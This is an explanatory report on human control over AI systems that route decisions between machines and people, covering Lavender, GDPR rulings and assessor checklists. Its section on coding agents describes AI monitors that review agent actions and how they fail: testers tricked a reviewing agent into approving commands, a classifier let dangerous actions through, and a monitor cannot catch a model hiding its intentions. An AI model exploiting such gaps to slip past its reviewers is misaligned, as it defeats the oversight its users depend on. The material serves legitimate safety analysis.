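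The best-known dispute concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people instead of vehicles. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. His report was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said the number depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. The officers also said that a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm the person was a man.

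If the 90% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A check that produces such a rate would measure the share of marked people who belonged to an armed group, not whether attacking any of them was lawful. Confirming that a target is male would catch very few wrong names, since nearly everyone on the list was presumably a man.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't check them. Part of the disagreement is about words, because a database that combines evidence into a ranking can serve much the same purpose as a system that identifies people. The most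 important part is factual. Records of how long analysts took and how often they rejected a name could settle it, but the military has not released them.

Evidence from the 2026 war in Iran is even thinner. Just Security cites the war to show that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, but it gives no figures for how many targets software proposed, how many of those people rejected, or how many were wrong. The example therefore supports the point that a policy about weapons alone misses much of the process, but it doesn't support any conclusion about accuracy.

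The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's AI projects on 14 October 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of the more than 300 projects that use AI. Their tasks include identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The GAO compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is non-binding guidance.

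| What officials told the GAO | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI principles | 4 |
| They didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Six teams had identified risks, which is not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that finds none may not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a threshold chosen in testing is a poor guide to how a system will perform as its surroundings and opponents change. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and the survey covered procedures rather than error rates.

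The office that helps to teach staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the GAO judged that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staffing and clarify the responsibilities of its oversight office. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by 22 October. In a speech in January, Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

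### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to start negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to do so at a week-long conference in Geneva in November.

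The conference ended on 21 November without that commitment. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord, not necessarily binding, by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

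According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and the same rule will apply to any text the talks produce by 2028.

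## Working out who holds the decision

With the best router in the running example, an expert decides 3,000 cases and the machine settles 7,000 that nobody reads. The expert holds the decision on the 3,000, provided the expert does more than sign off on them. People disagree about who holds it on the other 7,000, and the answer determines who is responsible for the 70 errors among them.

### The argument that people keep control

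People choose the router's goal by deciding how bad each error is, how much a review is worth and which outcomes the machine may never produce. The router applies those choices, passes the hard cases to an expert and stops when a manager switches it off. On this view, a manager who sets a threshold has decided the easy cases in advance and still controls them. Few people would say that a department head loses control of small claims by telling clerks to pay any claim under $200.

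A threshold may even give the manager more control than she had before. Suppose 20 experts used to read the claims, each with unwritten habits about how much evidence was enough. The manager could not see those habits or change them all at once. A threshold is a written standard that applies to every case. She can test it on last year's records before using it, and withdraw it quickly if it works badly.

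Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer philosophical support for this position in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, arguing that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. They write mainly about weapons and reject the claim that an operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens, but they also deny that following official procedures is enough for meaningful control.

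### The argument that the router decides

Whoever chooses which cases a person sees also decides what happens to the rest. The manager can stop the machine, but she needs a reason to. With a confidence cutoff, nobody who could give her that reason sees the 200 errors on unusual cases.

The comparison with the department head also has a weakness. She can see whether a claim is under $200, but she can't tell from reading it whether the machine will give it a confidence of 0.94 or 0.96, so she doesn't know which claims her threshold covers. A clerk who pays a small claim may also notice something odd and ask about it, whereas the machine refers a claim only if its score falls below the threshold.

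The expert may not fully hold the decision on deferred cases either. Oktenli argues in an opinion article in *Military AI* that when a person defers to a confidence score they can't interpret, the machine has in effect decided and the human has "supplied a signature", as in batch approval. He proposes automatically reducing the machine's authority when a case falls outside the conditions in which the machine was tested.

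Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with exceptions for systems that intercept incoming munitions. It bases the figure partly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Five seconds might let an operator understand a recommendation, but the delay would not help in cases that never reach an operator.

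### Changing the price of a review

In the running example, each review prevents an average of 0.07 errors on ambiguous cases and 0.10 on unusual ones, so the price of a review determines which of these two kinds of case the best router defers.

| Price of a review | Cases deferred | Errors | Errors plus the price of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 of an error | 3,000 | 330 | 510 |
| 0.08 of an error | 1,000 | 470 | 550 |

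If an error costs $1,000, the cost of each expert review has risen from $60 to $80. A pay rise for the experts or a new estimate of how long they take could cause that increase. The change moves 2,000 ambiguous cases from the expert to the machine and adds 140 errors, without anyone looking at a case.

The new price isn't a mistake if a review really costs 0.08. Deferring all 3,000 cases would then bring the total to 570, so the router saves the organisation 20 units by deferring fewer. But the organisation saves the cost of 2,000 reviews, while the people whose cases the machine gets wrong may bear much of the harm from the 140 extra errors. When the price is close to 0.07, the organisation has almost no reason to prefer either arrangement, but applicants still have a strong reason to prefer that every case be deferred.

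The net figure also doesn't show how many outcomes change. If the questions are yes-or-no and the machine's errors are independent of the expert's, the two disagree on about 412 of the 2,000 cases. Moving the cases to the machine makes 276 right answers wrong and 136 wrong answers right. Once the expert stops reading the cases, nobody can tell which answers changed.

If the manager knew what the new price would do, this supports the view that people are in control. She could have applied both prices to last month's cases, listed the ones that would be routed differently and asked an expert to read 50 of them. The expert would have found seven or eight machine errors on average. If she then approved the change, she decided that the savings justified the errors, and anyone who disagrees knows to ask her.

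If an accountant updated the price in a spreadsheet and the router read it from there, nobody made that decision. The accountant caused the change and could reverse it, but did not know it affected 2,000 people. Being able to change a number gives someone control over decisions only if they know which decisions depend on it.

The same shift can happen if the price stays at 0.06 but the organisation retrains the router on new records. Suppose the new version estimates the expert's error rate on ambiguous cases at 10% instead of 8%. It then calculates an advantage of only 0.05 and keeps all 2,000 cases for the machine. If the expert's true error rate is still 8%, the total is again 470 errors. An organisation that logs only changes to the price or threshold would have no record of the shift.

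### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control requires that people effectively determine a consequential decision and answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, which both come from philosophical work on when a person is responsible for an action.

Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. One illustration is software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it was tracking the snow and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

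Suppose the manager wants an expert to decide whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the machine. To test a confidence cutoff, she can take an ordinary case that the machine keeps and ask what the router would do if the case were ambiguous. The machine's confidence score would fall and the case would go to the expert, as she wants. If the case were unusual instead, the score would stay the same and the machine would keep it, even though the expert would be more likely to be right.

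A learned router that catches 700 of the 1,000 unusual cases does better, but it's hard to say whether that is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the required reliability to be set for each purpose, so assessors can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the condition holds.

They also leave open whose reasons should count, requiring only that the reasons be human and relevant. They accept that a system can be under meaningful control while it pursues bad goals. An insurer that raises the price of a review to save money, knowing that more patients will get wrong answers, is in control in this sense. A critic should object to the insurer's choice instead of claiming that it lost control.

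An organisation can also meet the tracking condition without improving the router. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely handle pedestrians and cyclists. An insurer could similarly send every request for a newly introduced treatment to the expert, whatever its score, so that the router doesn't have to detect that these requests are unusual.

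The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver who could not drive safely is responsible because they chose to drink.

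Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the machine's confidence is misleading on unusual cases, but think the insurer is responsible for how it uses the product. The insurer's manager accepts that responsibility but believes that a confidence of 0.966 is equally reliable for every kind of case. Tracing requires one person who both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility, and here nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Requiring the manager to read a page of error rates for each kind of case before she approves the threshold would close much of the gap.

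Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people who work with such a system also have a duty to check whether it lets them do what they ought to do, and that its designers must not make this check unduly difficult. An expert who can't open any of the cases the machine decided can't make this check.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* works out the tracking condition for cars that switch between a driver and an autopilot. Like a router, these cars pass control between a person and a machine. But a driver can watch the road while the autopilot steers, whereas the expert doesn't see the cases the machine keeps.

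One weakness of the tracing condition is that a single person can satisfy it without having any power over the system today. A designer who understood everything and then left the company might count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by adding that there should always be people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. For a router, that means someone who can change the threshold and receives evidence about the cases below it.

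### When a score counts as the decision

A similar dispute over credit scores has arisen in European law. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union and usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German company involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. The company disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. If that defence had succeeded, no single company would have had to explain the refusal.

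Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The court identified three conditions for it to apply:

- There must be a decision.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

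The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the third condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether the person gets credit.

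The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works.

The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include at least the right to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision.

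Later rulings and commentary still focus on what the human does with the score. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), published in a Dutch law journal, explains that whether a decision rests solely on profiling now depends on how the profiling affects the conduct of the person who acts on it. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), restated the same test in June 2026, under which profiling is itself the decision when it decisively guides someone else's action and so significantly affects the person profiled.

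The longest-running test comes from Austria's public employment service, which developed software that used personal data to estimate job seekers' prospects but gave its advisers the final say. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) recounts the objection that this final say came from internal guidelines that did not bind the service and that nobody outside could review, so an adviser might in some cases rely on the software's profile alone.

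According to Eurofound (2025), a lower court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the software complied with the GDPR and that the advisers kept full decision-making authority. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), who analysed the case before that ruling, had warned of significant risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure. The ruling shows that a score can inform a decision without being the decision itself, but an organisation has to convince a court that its staff make the decision.

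People may not learn much about a score even when Article 22 applies. According to Blasek (2025), in a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court held that the duty to give meaningful information about an automated decision does not require a company to disclose its algorithm. A patient could therefore learn that a router had assigned the case to the machine without learning the formula it used.

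### Whether a routing score could qualify

None of these rulings concerned a router that chooses between a machine and a person. The closest guidance comes from the Netherlands, where software selects the tax returns that officials check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority advised on this system in October 2024 (Eerste Kamer, 2024). The authority treated the choice of whether to send a return for manual checking as a decision based on profiling, and classed the fully automated tax assessment as a decision with legal effect under Article 22.

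The government told parliament in 2025 that, as it understood the advice, an agency may use automated selection without a specific law under certain conditions. According to its answer, published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2025), the selection must serve only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, any consequences for the person must follow only after meaningful human handling, and further conditions apply. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the government accepted that Article 22 can apply even when a person takes the final decision.

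In the running example, the answer depends on the case. When the machine decides a case, it usually doesn't matter legally whether the routing score is also a decision, because the machine's refusal of a request is already a decision and needs its own justification. The insurer faces an extra requirement because health data belong to a special category, and automated decisions based on such data need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

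The routing score matters more when one company supplies the router and another makes the decisions. Suppose a vendor's score determines which claims an insurer's staff read, and the insurer pays or refuses the rest without human review. The insurer may be unable to explain why no person read a claim, and the vendor may say it only supplies a number. The EU court closed a similar gap in SCHUFA, so a court could plausibly treat the vendor's score as a decision.

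On deferred cases, the score is unlikely to qualify if the expert judges the case independently. It could qualify if the expert just follows the machine, but counting how often they agree won't show which is happening. The SCHUFA court relied on a finding about "almost all cases", which fits both an expert who approves everything and the careful expert under the one-sided rule, who upholds about 95% of the machine's refusals. Testing the expert with deliberately wrong suggestions would give better evidence.

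Deferring a case can also affect the person concerned. The Dutch authority warned that automatically storing or sharing the result of a selection for other uses, without meaningful human intervention, will quickly have a significant effect on the person. For example, an insurer might record that its router flagged a patient and use that record to set next year's premium. The flag would then affect the patient even if the expert had approved the original request.

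The main argument against counting a routing score under Article 22 is that the score predicts whether the machine or the expert will be right, not whether the patient deserves treatment. The distinction is reasonable, but the router makes its prediction from the patient's own data, and the article covers automated processing in general, not only profiling. It is harder to say whether losing the chance of a human reader affects someone significantly enough, and these rulings don't settle that.

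### Coding agents that ask less often

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Some commands are dangerous, such as deleting a production database, so the agents used to ask for approval constantly. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began using other AI models to review their agents' requests in place of the user. In these systems the router is a learned model, and each case it routes is an action by another model.

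*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its version, called Auto-review, internally. The agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it may act freely. A second agent approves or denies each request to act outside the sandbox. The paper's illustration follows 10,000 actions.

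| What happens to the action | User approves manually | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| User decides | 720 | 3 |
| Reviewing agent approves | 0 | 713 |
| Reviewing agent denies, and Codex finds a safer way | 0 | 4 |

In medicine, a router trained by learning to defer sends doubtful cases to a person, whereas the reviewing agent settles most doubtful cases itself. More than half of its denials go no further than the agent that made the request, and only three actions in 10,000 reach the user. The proportions vary with the work and the settings.

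OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate, since the sandbox stays the same and the same requests need approval. But this debate is about who the reviewer is, and the swap moves the judgement on 717 requests from a person to a model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three layers for deciding whether an agent's action can go ahead. Actions that only read information are allowed, as are edits to files within the project, which the user can later undo. A classifier checks everything else against more than 20 rules about what to block. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

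In that test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones that agents had actually attempted. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In terms of the tracking condition, it responded to something that looked like the user's consent rather than to actual consent.

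Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that people were barely reviewing anything and approved 97% of requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Testers' sessions |
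|---|---|
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Both | 137 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that asking people about everything gives them little control, but it has limits. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes would have no consequences for them, the company that ran the study sells the product, and the study compares the classifier with tired people answering routine questions. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do exercise judgement when a question is worth asking. That suggests asking people fewer, better questions rather than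 none.

Independent opinion is divided on the remaining risk. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more outside confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Testers misled Trębacz and colleagues' reviewing agent into approving commands, and the researchers say the agent can't protect against a model that hides its intentions.

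Whether users still hold the decision depends on what they know and what they can change. Users can switch modes at any time, and administrators can set the default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each command himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. He meets the requirements of tracing because he knows the limits, accepts responsibility and reserves the dangerous actions for himself.

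A user who never changed the setting is in a different position, because Anthropic changed who reviews their commands. The product displayed a notice, but the user may not know that the classifier misses some dangerous actions. It helps that the company publishes the classifier's miss rates and recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But if a user assumes the default is safe while the company assumes users understand the risk, the company has the knowledge and the user has the responsibility. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on these plans, whose users may know less about software.

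### Questions an assessor can answer from documents

An assessor can find out whether an organisation controls its router without settling the philosophical dispute. Five questions cover most of it, and the answers should be in existing documents.

| Question | What to read | Answers that show control | Answers that show its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold? | The approval record | A named person approved it after seeing how many cases and errors each option would move | It is the vendor's default, or nobody knows |
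| Who may change it? | Access rights, vendor contract | A few named people, with a second approval for large changes | Any engineer, a software update or automatic retraining can change it |
| Is each change logged? | Change log, weekly coverage figures | Each change to the price, threshold or model has a date, a reason and an expected effect | Coverage moved and the log shows nothing |
| Can anyone open any case? | Permissions, access log | Staff can open and reverse machine-decided cases, and have done so | Staff can open only deferred cases, or have never opened others |
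| Who answers for machine-decided cases? | Job descriptions, complaint files | A named person receives the audit results and has corrected decisions | The vendor and the organisation each name the other, or experts take the blame for cases they never saw |

The third question is the easiest to check independently. In the running example, raising the price from 0.06 to 0.08 increases the machine's share of the cases from 70% to 90%. An assessor can plot weekly coverage and ask for the log entry behind every jump. This would also catch a retrained router that moved the same 2,000 cases without a change in price. Some jumps will have innocent causes, such as a seasonal rise in ordinary cases, but the organisation should be able to identify them.

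Records of what people did are better evidence of who holds the decision than policies about what they may do. The critics of the Austrian software made this point about the internal guidelines that gave advisers the final say. A right to open any case means little if, according to the access log, nobody opened a machine-decided case all year, unless the organisation can show that its random audits covered those cases. An approval signed a minute after the request arrived is weak evidence that the manager understood what would change.

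An organisation with a poor log can repair its records within weeks if a manager knows the error rates for each kind of case. If nobody knows those rates, even a complete log only shows who changed a number without understanding it. The most serious failure is being unable to reopen machine-decided cases, because the organisation can then neither correct past errors nor learn from them.

Finding out whether the router responds to the right features of a case takes an audit of the cases themselves, but documents can show whether anyone asked for one. A Dutch study of public agencies, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, assesses their risk-selection tools against the data protection authority's safeguards. These include examining the risk of discrimination beforehand, checking for it periodically afterward, and allowing legal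 effects only after meaningful human intervention. For a router, the assessor should ask for the audit results by kind of case and by group of people, and for the name of whoever read them.

The answers may differ between parts of the same system. An insurer might show full control over refusals, where a doctor reads every file. It might show none over approvals, where a vendor's default has applied since installation. The assessor should report refusals and approvals separately, because a single verdict would hide the part that nobody controls.
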